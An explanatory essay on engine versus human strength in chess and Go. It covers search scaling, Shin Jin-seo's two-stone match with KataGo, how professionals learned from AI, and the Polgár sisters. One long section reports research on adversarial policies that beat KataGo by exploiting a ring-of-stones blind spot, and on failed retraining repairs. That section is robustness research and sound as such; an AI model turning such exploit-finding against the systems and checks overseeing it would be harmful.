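EvilNalu's results give a rough measure of how much the software has improved. To play at 2850, Stockfish 1.0 examined about 1.8 million positions a second, while version 17.1 would need to examine about 80, or roughly 1/23,000 as many. The computation needed has fallen by less, though still several thousandfold, because each position now takes longer to evaluate. On the same machine, version 17.1 examines only 35 per cent as many positions per second as version 6.

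### What doubling the search is worth

In 2013, Laskos had the engine Houdini 3 play thousands of games against itself, with one side examining twice as many positions per move as the other (*Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*). He tested twelve such doublings, five of which are below.

| Positions per move | Rating gain | Draws | Wins per loss for the faster side |
|---|---|---|---|
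| 4,000 against 2,000 | 303 | 16% | 11.0 |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 208 | 27% | 6.6 |
| 256,000 against 128,000 | 136 | 43% | 4.7 |
| 2 million against 1 million | 93 | 57% | 4.1 |
| 8 million against 4 million | 78 | 64% | 4.1 |

The gain from each doubling falls by about three-quarters over the whole range. Part of the fall comes from draws, as several testers argue in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*. When a strong engine plays a slower copy of itself, the slower copy often draws, which reduces the rating difference. If we apply the Elo formula to wins and losses alone, the gain falls from 416 points to 247, a much smaller decline. At high speeds, extra search still finds better moves, but they decide fewer games.

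*Doubling of time control*, by the tester Andreas Strangmüller, posting as fastgm, found the same pattern with Komodo 9.3. The first doubling, from about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds per move, gained 144 points, and the eighth, from 25 to 50 seconds, gained 51. At every speed, a doubling let Komodo search about 1.8 plies deeper, so the number of positions grew by a factor of only about 1.5 per ply, compared with 30 for a program that follows every legal move. Since each doubling added about the same depth, the gains must have shrunk because each further ply added less strength.

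A thousandfold speed advantage is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Its value in rating points depends heavily on the starting speed.

| Starting point | Value of ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Houdini 3, 2,000 positions per move | 1,841 |
| Houdini 3, 8,000 positions per move | 1,415 |
| Komodo 9.3, 0.2 seconds per move | About 820 |

The first two figures are sums of Laskos's measured steps. For Komodo, the eight measured doublings total 766 points, and a curve another forum member fitted to the results adds 33 and 20 points for the next two doublings. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026), one poster claims that today's top engines gain almost nothing from another doubling. This is plausible for games between them, since they draw so many, but he gives no measurements.

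These numbers probably overstate how much speed helps against other opponents, because both sides in the tests used the same program. A faster copy has the same chess knowledge as the slower one and searches deeper, so it is especially good at beating it. *Elo points gain from doubling time* reports that Komodo 5 gained 93 and 81 points from two doublings in games against Houdini, while version 9.3 gained 112 and 101 from similar doublings against itself. Adding 1,841 points to Carlsen's rating would therefore not give Stockfish's. Hippke's results imply a much smaller gain. When he cut Stockfish 8's speed by a factor of about 1,500, its rating fell from about 3400 to 2850, or 52 points per doubling. At that rate, a thousandfold speed advantage would add only about 520 points, though the true gain against people could be well above that because his ratings combine several engine pools.

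### How much is speed and how much is judgement

Ruoss and colleagues also tested Leela and DeepMind's self-taught chess program, AlphaZero, each with and without search. The results show the effect of changing the network or the search alone.

| Network | Evaluating every legal move, no search | Searching 400 positions |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2418 | 2858 |

The weakest and strongest combinations of network and search are 866 points apart. Search adds 478 points to AlphaZero's network and 440 to Leela's, while replacing AlphaZero's network with Leela's adds 426 points without search and 388 with it. Search therefore accounts for slightly more than half the difference, and better evaluation for the rest. This is the clearest split in these studies, but it compares two programs with little search and doesn't measure the gap between Stockfish and people.

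Stockfish 17.1's lead over Carlsen depends on both speed and software, and can't be split simply between the two. Slowing the engine to about 10,000 positions per move removes the whole lead. But Stockfish 1.0 needed more than a million positions a second to reach that level, so the slowed engine competes with Carlsen only because its software is so much better. It evaluates positions better and makes better choices about which lines to skip, so it gets more out of each second of search.

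The Leela and DeepMind networks need only about 30 evaluations per move, but each takes so much arithmetic that they can still depend on a very fast computer. The 2026 Leela network performs 7.6 billion operations per evaluation. A 486 that managed 70 million operations a second would need nearly two minutes to run one evaluation and produce a first choice of move, which is about as long as a grandmaster has for a move in a classical game.

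These networks also got their judgement from search. Stockfish searched every move in ChessBench, and the 2026 Leela network learned from games in which an earlier version examined 600 positions per move. Training stores some of the benefit of that search in the network's weights, so the network can judge in one step what the engine it learned from had to calculate.

Networks that play without explicit search may still do something like it internally. A transformer processes a position in a series of layers, and Ruoss and colleagues suggest that later layers could continue a calculation begun in earlier ones. When they kept the total number of weights constant, a network with two layers solved 55 per cent of the test puzzles and one with 16 solved 81 per cent, although four layers did worse than two and 32 did no better than 16. Monroe and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jenner and others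 that found evidence of learned planning inside a Leela network.

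## What professionals learned from stronger machines in Go and chess

Leela learned chess by a method that Google DeepMind first developed for Go. Until 2015, the best Go programs played only as well as good amateurs, so professionals had nobody stronger to learn from and could only guess how far they were from perfect play. DeepMind's AlphaGo overtook them in 2016. Later games against engines let us check those guesses and show how much experts improve once they have a stronger player to study.

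In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, and White normally gets about seven points in compensation. A weaker player takes Black and starts with two or more stones already on the board. Nordic Go Dojo's *Table*, a guide to handicap values, equates a difference of one rank with one stone. The scale isn't perfectly even, because Black moves first anyway and so gains only the points White gives up in a "one-stone" handicap. But extra stones distort the game less than removing a knight or a rook distorts chess.

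### Three stones from God

Go players used to estimate how far top professionals were from perfect play by imagining a match against God. A 2005 forum thread, *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* (BobMyers, 2005), quotes Bruce Wilcox's book *EZ-GO*, which says that most estimates placed God three ranks above the top professionals, and that one professional reportedly wouldn't bet his life on a game with a handicap of fewer than four stones. A participant in the online discussion *How much stronger can AI be?* remembered Shin Jin-seo, now the world's top-ranked player, saying that he was three stones from perfect play and would bet everything he owned on a four-stone game. Both accounts are second-hand anecdotes, and Shin was about 16 when AlphaGo appeared, so he probably said this afterwards, if he said it at all.

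By the American rating rule that BobMyers quotes, a player who is one stone stronger wins 83 per cent of even games (a gap of 275 Elo points), and one who is two stones stronger wins 97 per cent (604 points). At the same rate, a player who is three stones stronger would win more than 99 per cent. BobMyers thought the percentages seemed high, but even if they are, professionals who estimated that a perfect player would be three stones stronger than them expected to lose nearly every even game against it.

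AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea 4–1 in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, both on even terms. Its 37th move in the second game against Lee surprised him and the commentators. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues still use the move as their main example of machine knowledge that people lacked.

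These matches are weak evidence of how many handicap stones the gap was worth. Lee's one win in five puts him about 240 rating points behind the 2016 version, less than one stone by the American rule, but five games are very few. Ke Jie's three losses are consistent with a gap of either two stones or six. The winning margins don't help either, because AlphaGo played to maximize its chance of winning, not its score, and gave away points in the endgame when it was ahead.

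### Shin Jin-seo's match with two stones

A handicap match in Seoul in July 2026 gives a better measure. Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo, a leading open-source Go engine, and started each with two stones, a handicap he chose himself. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin said people simply cannot beat AI in an even game, but that three stones would give him the advantage.

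The time limits heavily favoured Shin Jin-seo. 羊城晚报's *韓国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game plus 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not think during his turns. His two-stone handicap was worth a lead of about 18½ points at the start.

| Game | Result for Shin Jin-seo | Points lost from the initial lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resigned when 28.8 points behind | 47 |
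| 2 | Won by 4½ | 14 |
| 3 | Won by 11½ | 7 |

In the third game he lost only about one point every 16 moves. The first game was a collapse. KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to a corner. He thought it may have lost KataGo a point, but it made his month of preparation useless. He later lost a fight on the lower side and resigned with nearly two hours left. Having time left did help him in the second game. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* quotes him as saying that he cut KataGo's central group in two only because he checked the clock and saw he had time to spare.

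Two wins out of three don't prove that the sides were evenly matched, because a player with a 30 per cent chance in each game would win such a series about one time in five. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes Shin Jin-seo as saying he still couldn't claim to beat KataGo consistently with two stones. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice at this handicap.

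A rough calculation from Shin Jin-seo's games with a two-stone handicap suggests that he is about 680 rating points weaker than KataGo and would win about one even game in 50. The broadcast's model gave Black a 99 per cent chance of winning at the start. Such models assume that both sides play about as well as the engine, so two stones are worth about 800 points between equal players. Shin won two of the three games, which corresponds to an advantage of about 120 points, and the other 680 are the estimated gap in strength. If he had lost the last game, the estimate would be about 920 points.

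So it is not absurd to think that today's best player is three stones weaker than perfect play. Perfect play must be better than KataGo's, perhaps much better, since even amateurs have beaten strong Go engines with unusual play, as the next section describes. Before the match, some analysts suggested a top professional might need six stones against the engine, which now looks like too many.

The older estimates were about players who had never studied with an engine. The professional Park Jung-sang, who commentated on the match, told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from AI, even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult. If he is right, the professionals of 2005 would have needed at least three stones against an engine, and more against a perfect player. The older estimates were therefore probably too optimistic, but not wildly so.

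### Better moves after 2016

After losing to AlphaGo, Lee Sedol said it had made him realise he must study Go more. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, tested whether such study had improved professionals' play. They took 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021 and had KataGo simulate 10,000 continuations for each. They scored each move as 100 minus the difference, in percentage points, between its chance of winning and that of KataGo's choice. If KataGo's move has a 55 per cent chance of winning and the professional's has 52 per cent, the score is 97.

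Allowing for changes in who was playing, move quality stayed comparatively flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. The average gain was about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance per move. The study covers the first 60 moves of each game, 30 by each player, so a professional who improved by that much on every move would gain about 18 points against an opponent who hadn't improved. The real benefit is smaller, because KataGo's percentages are based on near-faultless play from then on, and professionals have many chances to lose the advantage.

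KataGo was also used to rate the play, so professionals who copied the kinds of moves similar engines choose would score well even where those engines are wrong. Because KataGo is much stronger than any person, this can explain only a little of the rise.

The timing alone doesn't prove that engines caused the improvement. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe two other Go studies that provide more evidence. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of play stayed fairly stable until a free engine came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years, with younger players gaining considerably more. The best evidence that the engines were responsible comes from the other study, from 2021, which compared professionals who had access to the new engines with players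 who were serving in the Korean army and did not. Only those with access improved significantly.

### Are the gains just memorised openings?

Shin and colleagues also measured originality by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. After 2016, professionals played this move earlier in the game. These novel moves scored 0.61 points worse than other moves before 2016, but only 0.09 points worse afterwards.

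The study's title credits novelty with the improvement, but in its data, novel moves directly account for little of it. Each game has only one novel move out of 60. The gain on that move was 0.52 points larger than the 0.6-point gain on the other moves, which adds less than 0.01 to the average. A novel move might still lead to positions that players handle better, and Shin and colleagues leave the cause open.

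They made several checks for memorisation:

- About 40 per cent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers removed these, the remaining moves still showed the improvement.
- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- Players gave better replies immediately after an opponent departed from the engine's line.
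- Adding 600,000 moves from engine games to the older records hardly changed the rise in novelty.

These checks rule out the possibility that professionals simply memorised whole openings, but they are weaker evidence against memorised parts of an opening. Much early play in Go consists of corner sequences, called joseki, that a player can reuse even when the rest of the board is new. In the second game of the 2026 match, Shin Jin-seo followed one for more than 50 moves without an error, and it settled a quarter of the board. The full position may never have occurred before, but he knew that corner thoroughly. A player can also remember an engine's second choice, or a general preference for one shape over another.

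These are the kind of patterns that template theory describes, so memory and understanding are hardly rivals here.

The study covers only the first 60 moves because learning from AI seemed to be concentrated early in the game. Professional games often last more than 200 moves, so the study leaves out most of the close fighting and all of the endgame.

### Slower progress in chess

Chess players have had strong engines for much longer than Go players. Bilalić and colleagues used Stockfish 16 to grade more than 11.6 million moves in classical games played from 1985 to 2021. The moves were by each year's top 20 players, the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65. The researchers left out the first ten moves of each game and everything after move 60.

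The best players' accuracy improved gradually, and the statistical tests detected no sudden jump. Between the mid-1990s and 2010, the share of their moves that matched the engine's rose by only about two percentage points. Strittmatter and colleagues had found a rise of more than eight points over the same years, but they studied only world champions and their opponents.

The juniors' play jumped around 1999, but powerful home computers, game databases and the internet all reached them at about that time, and the study can't separate these influences. The engines on sale didn't match the very best players until the early 2000s, but the juniors were about 200 rating points weaker than those players, so they could learn from the engines earlier. An earlier comparison that Bilalić and colleagues cite fits this explanation. In the 1980s, West German players, who could buy chess computers, improved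 more than Soviet players, who couldn't, and training with a computer helped only those weaker than the machine.

Over four decades, the top players' accuracy rose with the strength of the best available engine, with a correlation of 0.75. On its own, this is weak evidence that players learned from the engines, because almost any two things that increase over that long a period will correlate.

Neural engines have had no clear effect on top players' accuracy so far. It didn't rise when the engines arrived, and it fell in 2020 and 2021, when faster games had become common and the pandemic had moved many events online. Older players did improve, but they started in the mid-2010s, before the new engines appeared, and the data on them are sparse. Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero and went unbeaten for 125 games between 2018 and 2020, yet his accuracy was highest around 2012 and 2013. His new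 style may have made the game harder for his opponents without bringing his own moves closer to Stockfish's.

One reason chess differs from Go is that chess engines were already well ahead of people before neural networks, rated about 3050 against 2850 for the best human. In Go, by the ratings Choi and colleagues use, the best earlier program was at about 2000 and the best human at nearly 4000, so professionals had no program strong enough to learn from. The new engines passed 5000, about a thousand points above the best human.

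The two studies also measured different parts of the game. Shin and colleagues looked only at the opening and the moves right after it, while Bilalić and colleagues excluded the start of every game. If engines mainly teach people how to open, the effect would look large in the Go study and small in the chess study even if players of both games had learned the same amount.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

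An engine shows its preferred move and a score for the position, but not the idea behind them. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues tried to extract ideas directly from AlphaZero that people didn't already have.

The researchers took two lines, or sequences of moves, from AlphaZero's search that started from the same position, one that AlphaZero preferred and one that was worse. They recorded the numbers inside the network as it evaluated each position. They then looked for a pattern, using as few of those numbers as possible, that was stronger at every step of the preferred line than at the same step of the worse one. Each such pattern was a candidate concept.

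To be kept, a concept then had to be teachable, meaning that example positions helped another program play similar positions better. It also had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.

In one example, White can continue an obvious attack on Black's king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

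Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and then took a second test. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the second test. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the work, each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles.

That result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak, and Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and small. If the puzzles were divided evenly between the two tests and the lesson, each test had 12 to 16, so one more correct answer would raise a score by six to eight percentage points. If every player had been equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all four would have risen one time in sixteen. The second test used new puzzles, which may have been easier, and no control group practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers. After watching several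 quiet, surprising plans, a grandmaster might also simply start looking for moves like them. Since a correct answer meant matching AlphaZero's move, the experiment doesn't show that anyone went on to win more games.

### How much of the gap was missing knowledge

Slow calculation and limited working memory do not easily explain the Go results on their own. Human players therefore also lacked knowledge of the game that generations of full-time professionals had not found by playing one another.

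The gap that remains between professionals and machines isn't necessarily a fixed human limit. Choi and colleagues found that players' improvement levelled off after two years, but those players had mostly learned Go without engines. The younger ones gained more, and the chess juniors of 1999 suggest that growing up with a strong program matters. Better teaching might also convey ideas that players can't work out from a list of an engine's preferred moves.

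Calculation probably accounts for much of the remaining gap between professionals and engines in Go. Shin Jin-seo planned to avoid fighting where possible. 羊城晚报 describes this as the usual human approach against engines, because an engine that starts a fight has almost certainly calculated the consequences. Analysing professional moves after move 60 would help test this explanation. If those moves have barely improved despite a decade of study with engines, missing knowledge is less likely to explain the errors there.

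## Amateurs who beat superhuman Go programs

Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone head start and five hours per game to beat KataGo twice in three games. Kellin Pelrine, a much weaker player, has beaten a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones. He exploited a weakness that another program had found over about a million games.

### Training an opponent against a frozen engine

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether an engine far stronger than people is also hard to beat when an opponent looks for its weaknesses. The engine, KataGo, had learned by playing against itself. They trained a new network, the attacker, only on its own moves from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies, so it planned for the moves KataGo would probably play, including bad ones.

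The attacker started with random weights and would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, so it first played early versions of KataGo that didn't search. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to versions that searched more.

An earlier attacker had exploited the scoring rules to win 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. A Go game ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the rules used for computer games. A simple ban on early passing stopped this attack completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against KataGo with the ban in place, and it found a more serious weakness. These are the second attacker's results against the 2022 network without the ban.

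| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this network is superhuman once it searches more than 128 positions per move. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helped KataGo, although with so few games the drop in the attacker's win rate from 82 to 72 per cent could be chance. The attacker searched only 600 positions per move.

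At ordinary Go, the attacker is very weak. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. In more than 2,300 games on a public server, it reached only a beginner's rank.

### A ring of stones

In Go, a group of connected stones stays on the board as long as at least one empty point touches it. The opponent captures the whole group by filling the last empty point next to it.

The attacker places a small group in one quarter of the board, where it looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a closed ring. The attacker then slowly builds a wall around the outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker fills the ring's last empty point and takes all its stones.

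In one game, KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 90 per cent before move 10. The attacker started the inner group on move 20 and the outer wall on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think even a player with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move. KataGo typically estimates its chances at above 99 per cent for most of a game like this, often until one move before the capture.

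In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) showed that the ring itself can make an engine misjudge a position. An engine they had trained gave White an 80 per cent chance of winning in a position that Black was winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate fell to 2 per cent, which was about right.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network estimates a group's safety from local patterns, a method that fails for large ring-shaped groups. These rings are very rare in normal games, so self-play did little to correct the error.

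Searching further can make up for the error if the capture is close enough. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost while searching 1,600 positions per move and returned to the last point in each where it could still have won. When it searched 500,000 positions there, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten games. But when the attacker trained against versions that searched more, it learned to set up captures that took more moves to complete. In five positions from games KataGo played while searching a million positions per move, it still chose a losing move after searching a billion.

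KataGo calculates quickly and doesn't tire, so its problem here is closest to what we would call missing knowledge in a person.

### Winning without a computer

Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played its method without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won when he gave it three, five and nine stones. Wang and colleagues note that a professional with a nine-stone start would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

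Pelrine also beat KataGo and another engine, Leela Zero, when each searched 100,000 positions per move. Other people have since used rings to beat several more engines, so the weakness isn't limited to KataGo. The method still takes some skill, because the player must hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from ring positions he had chosen by hand. By May 2023, a retrained KataGo that searched ahead had won all 400 test games against the original attacker. But after more training, the attacker was winning again.

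Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other repairs. In the first, they spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In the second, they built a new engine around a transformer to test whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each engine. The May 2023 figure is from Wang and colleagues.

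| Engine | Attacker's wins at 4,096 positions per move | Attacker's wins at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer engine | – | 78% |

The figures for KataGo show that more than a year of training on ring positions had not removed the weakness. Their rise doesn't show that KataGo got worse, because the attackers differ from row to row.

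After the nine rounds, the engine lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had already played. The next attacker still beat it, using a ring with a slightly different arrangement of stones inside. People see these variants as the same trick, and Tseng and colleagues say that someone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against the rest.

The transformer engine played at a strong professional level and won two of three games against professionals, but it was just as easy to trap. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the research group's summary of this work, Wu confirmed that the attack on the transformer still relied on a ring. So the convolutional design is not the cause, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an engine that plays only against copies of itself rarely explores positions that neither side would choose.

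They also found a trick that needs no ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. An attacker using this trick won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

The repairs did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the engine from the nine rounds in 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move, but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. Pelrine beat the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 positions per move on his third attempt with one kind of ring, but he needed more than 20 attempts with another kind at 512. He beat the transformer engine more easily, even at 65,536.

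*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists these attacks among the known imperfections of Go programs but doesn't retest them. Shin Jin-seo's two wins in July 2026 don't appear to have involved a ring. Nobody seems to have published a new attack on KataGo's 2026 networks, so it is unclear whether the weakness remains.

### Fortresses in chess

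Chess engines have a milder problem with fortresses, which are unbreakable defensive set-ups. The online essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra pieces but can't make progress, and Black is safe just moving the king around. A person can see at once that the position is a draw. According to the essay, Stockfish scores it as winning for White until its search reaches the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

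The essay claims Leela does no better on these positions. That can't be true of every fortress, because in the game Monroe and Chalmers describe, a Leela network recognised the likely draw without any search. The essay doesn't name the versions tested, and one commenter mentions recent progress, so Stockfish 19 may no longer fail on this example.

The same commenter says the problem has lasted because a change to Stockfish must do well in a long series of games between versions of the engine, and fortresses are so rare that recognising them wins hardly any extra points. Historically, that small gain hasn't justified the more complicated code. The commenter thought it would be fairly easy to make a version that handled fortresses but was slightly weaker overall.

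The error is also less serious than in Go. An engine that overrates its winning chances against a fortress still draws, whereas KataGo loses the game when its ring is captured.

### Average and worst-case strength

Tests like Stockfish's measure average strength, meaning a player's expected score over the opponents it usually meets. Its worst-case strength is its expected score against whichever possible opponent does best against it. If s(A, B) is A's expected score against B, then

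worst-case strength of A = the minimum of s(A, B) over all possible opponents B

Nobody can calculate a Go program's worst-case score, because there are too many possible ways to play. But every successful attack sets an upper limit on it. When the 2022 KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, its worst-case score was at most 0.03.

A player can be very strong on average and still very weak in certain positions. Suppose rings occur in one ordinary game in 10,000 and KataGo loses every one of those games. Its average score falls by at most 0.0001, which is too little to notice in any rating list. But an opponent who can create a ring in nearly every game will win nearly every game.

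Elo ratings can't describe these results. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the 2022 KataGo has a rating of about 5120 when it searches 4,096 positions per move, compared with 3877 for the highest-rated human on the same scale. By the Elo formula, an attacker that beats KataGo 97 per cent of the time should be rated above 5700, yet a novice can beat the attacker. The formula assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C even more reliably. Here the results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors.

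Tseng and colleagues propose a fairly modest standard for worst-case play. An engine meets it if a person of ordinary skill who took over at the critical moments could not reliably do much better. None of the engines they tested met this standard, because an amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time.

### Whether people are level again

It took a machine to find the weakness behind these wins, so they don't show that people have caught up with Go engines. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many players, including professionals, had used it for practice and analysis. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Finding it took the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on one data-centre graphics processor. People still can't beat the engines without exploiting the weakness.

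Once the method was public, people could learn it from game records, and online players found new kinds of rings. Anyone who calls KataGo superhuman now has to specify whether the opponent knows how to trap it.

The attacker could also train against a frozen copy of its opponent, which no one can do with a human player. Someone who could play a million games against a frozen copy of Shin Jin-seo would probably find weaknesses in his play too. Leela's odds networks trained in a similar way against programs that imitate people, and they set traps that grandmasters fall into.

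People are better than these programs at noticing that a familiar method has stopped working. A player who loses a ring of stones in one game will probably watch for rings in the next. The KGS bot lost to the same plan repeatedly because its network doesn't change between games. Tseng and colleagues suggest engines that update themselves while an opponent is searching for an exploit, but they didn't test this.

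People don't always notice in time either. Many of the masters in Saariluoma's experiment chose the familiar checkmate when a shorter one was available. Nobody has measured how many games a strong player would lose to an unfamiliar trap before working out what was wrong.

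## The Polgár sisters and the effect of practice

The program that exposed KataGo's weakness played about a million games in training. People have time for far fewer, so they depend more on what they learn from each hour of practice. Psychologists disagree about how much practice explains the differences between players, and much of their debate has been about the Polgárs, a Hungarian family.

László Polgár, a teacher, decided before he had children to raise them to be geniuses. In *Raise a Genius!* (1989), he says that he and his wife Klara read about the childhoods of many eminent people and found that all had specialised early and had an adult beside them who was obsessed with their progress. He concluded that any healthy child could become outstanding with the right upbringing. He chose chess partly because he could judge his success objectively by results. After his second daughter was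 born, he also wanted to show that girls had the same intellectual ability as boys.

### Three daughters

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) quotes Polgár's advice to choose a child's field by the age of three or four. His eldest daughter, Susan, started chess at about that age. He introduced the pieces gradually, beginning with races between two kings, and then moved on to about 1,000 diagrams with checkmate in one move. The first full game came after three or four months. He wanted his daughters to succeed about ten times for every failure. Later they studied from a card index of some 200,000 records.

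Accounts differ on how long the sisters practised. Voosen (2015), in *Bringing Up Genius*, reports that they often practised for eight hours a day. An interviewer in Polgár's book mentions five or six, and Polgár's timetable for an ideal school has four. We therefore can't calculate how much practice each title took.

Polgár gives these ages and ratings.

| | Susan | Sofia | Judit |
|---|---|---|---|
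| Age at master level | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Age as international master | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| Age as grandmaster | 19–20 | – | 15 |
| Elo rating | 2567 | 2500 | 2735 |

Susan led the women's world list in 1984 and became the first woman to earn the grandmaster title by the same standards as men. Judit broke Bobby Fischer's record as the youngest grandmaster and reached the top ten of the overall world list. Sofia never became a grandmaster, but at 14 she scored 8½ out of 9 at a tournament in Rome, beating several Soviet grandmasters.

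### What one family can prove

Judit's career alone is enough to show that a woman can compete with the world's best players. Her father's main claim, that every healthy child could do as well, is much broader, and his three daughters' successes can't establish it.

The sisters' results are still some evidence that practice matters. If only one child in ten could reach this level with such training, three unrelated children would all do so only one time in a thousand. But sisters share many genes and the same determined parents, so the three results aren't independent. We are also more likely to hear about families that succeed. Fernand Gobet, whose work on chunks appears in an earlier section, told Voosen that he knew people who had tried the same thing and that most had failed.

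Polgár announced his aim in advance and began training his daughters before they had shown any talent. The case is good evidence that intensive early training was enough to make these children exceptional players, given whatever abilities they were born with. It doesn't show that they would have become ordinary players without the training, or that other children would have done as well. Polgár himself wrote that the results did not settle the question of heredity versus upbringing.

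The sisters' results also differed. By the Elo formula, Judit's listed rating gives her an expected score of 0.72 per game against Susan and 0.79 against Sofia. Judit overtook Susan, who was seven years older, despite having practised far less. The family's explanation is that Judit had the strongest will to win, while Sofia, whom many considered the most talented, had other interests. Judit also had better coaches and a master-level older sister to learn from, while Hungarian officials kept Susan from travelling abroad for years. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

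### What counts as deliberate practice

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, gave the best-known account of how practice produces experts. They define deliberate practice as activities specially designed to improve a person's current level of performance. It works best under these conditions:

- The learner concentrates and is trying to improve.
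- The task suits what the learner already knows.
- The learner gets immediate, informative feedback.
- The learner repeats the same or similar tasks.

Ideally a teacher diagnoses the learner's errors and chooses the exercises. Neither playing for fun nor competing counts as deliberate practice. Competitors have to perform their best on the day, so they rely on methods they already trust. Ericsson and colleagues use the example of a baseball batter, who may face 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, with only one or two relevant to a particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, he could face several hundred.

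The theory's central assumption is that performance rises with time spent on deliberate practice. Three constraints limit that time. Practice requires money, teachers and facilities. It isn't enjoyable in itself, so people need another reason to do it. It is also tiring, so nobody can do more each day than they can recover from. Ericsson and colleagues argue that reaching international level within these limits takes about ten years.

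They reject any important role for innate ability, except in a few cases such as height, but they accept that heredity may affect motivation and the capacity to work hard. Ericsson and Charness (1994), in *Expert Performance*, add that practice can produce skills that get around basic limits on working memory, which fits the evidence on chunks and templates.

Ericsson and colleagues cite the Polgárs as support for their theory of deliberate practice, though they concede that the family's case doesn't exclude heredity. But the sisters' training only partly fits the theory, because their father mixed study with many tournaments and blitz games and insisted that the work should be enjoyable. Their success is better evidence for the value of an early start and long hours than for that of deliberate practice in the strict sense.

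### Hours and ratings

In 2005, Neil Charness and colleagues published one of the largest studies of chess practice. They asked roughly 400 tournament players, rated from 1150 to 2650, to recall how much time they had spent on serious study, tournaments and lessons. Total hours of serious study predicted ratings better than tournament play or lessons did. Players who reached higher ratings had studied more during their first ten years of serious chess.

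In *The Impact of Domain-Specific Experience on Chess Skill* (2019), Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues reanalysed the data for the 377 players whose peak rating was known. A typical player had studied for about 2,600 hours by that peak. Their correlations imply that ten times as much study goes with a peak rating about 300 points higher, or roughly 90 points for each doubling.

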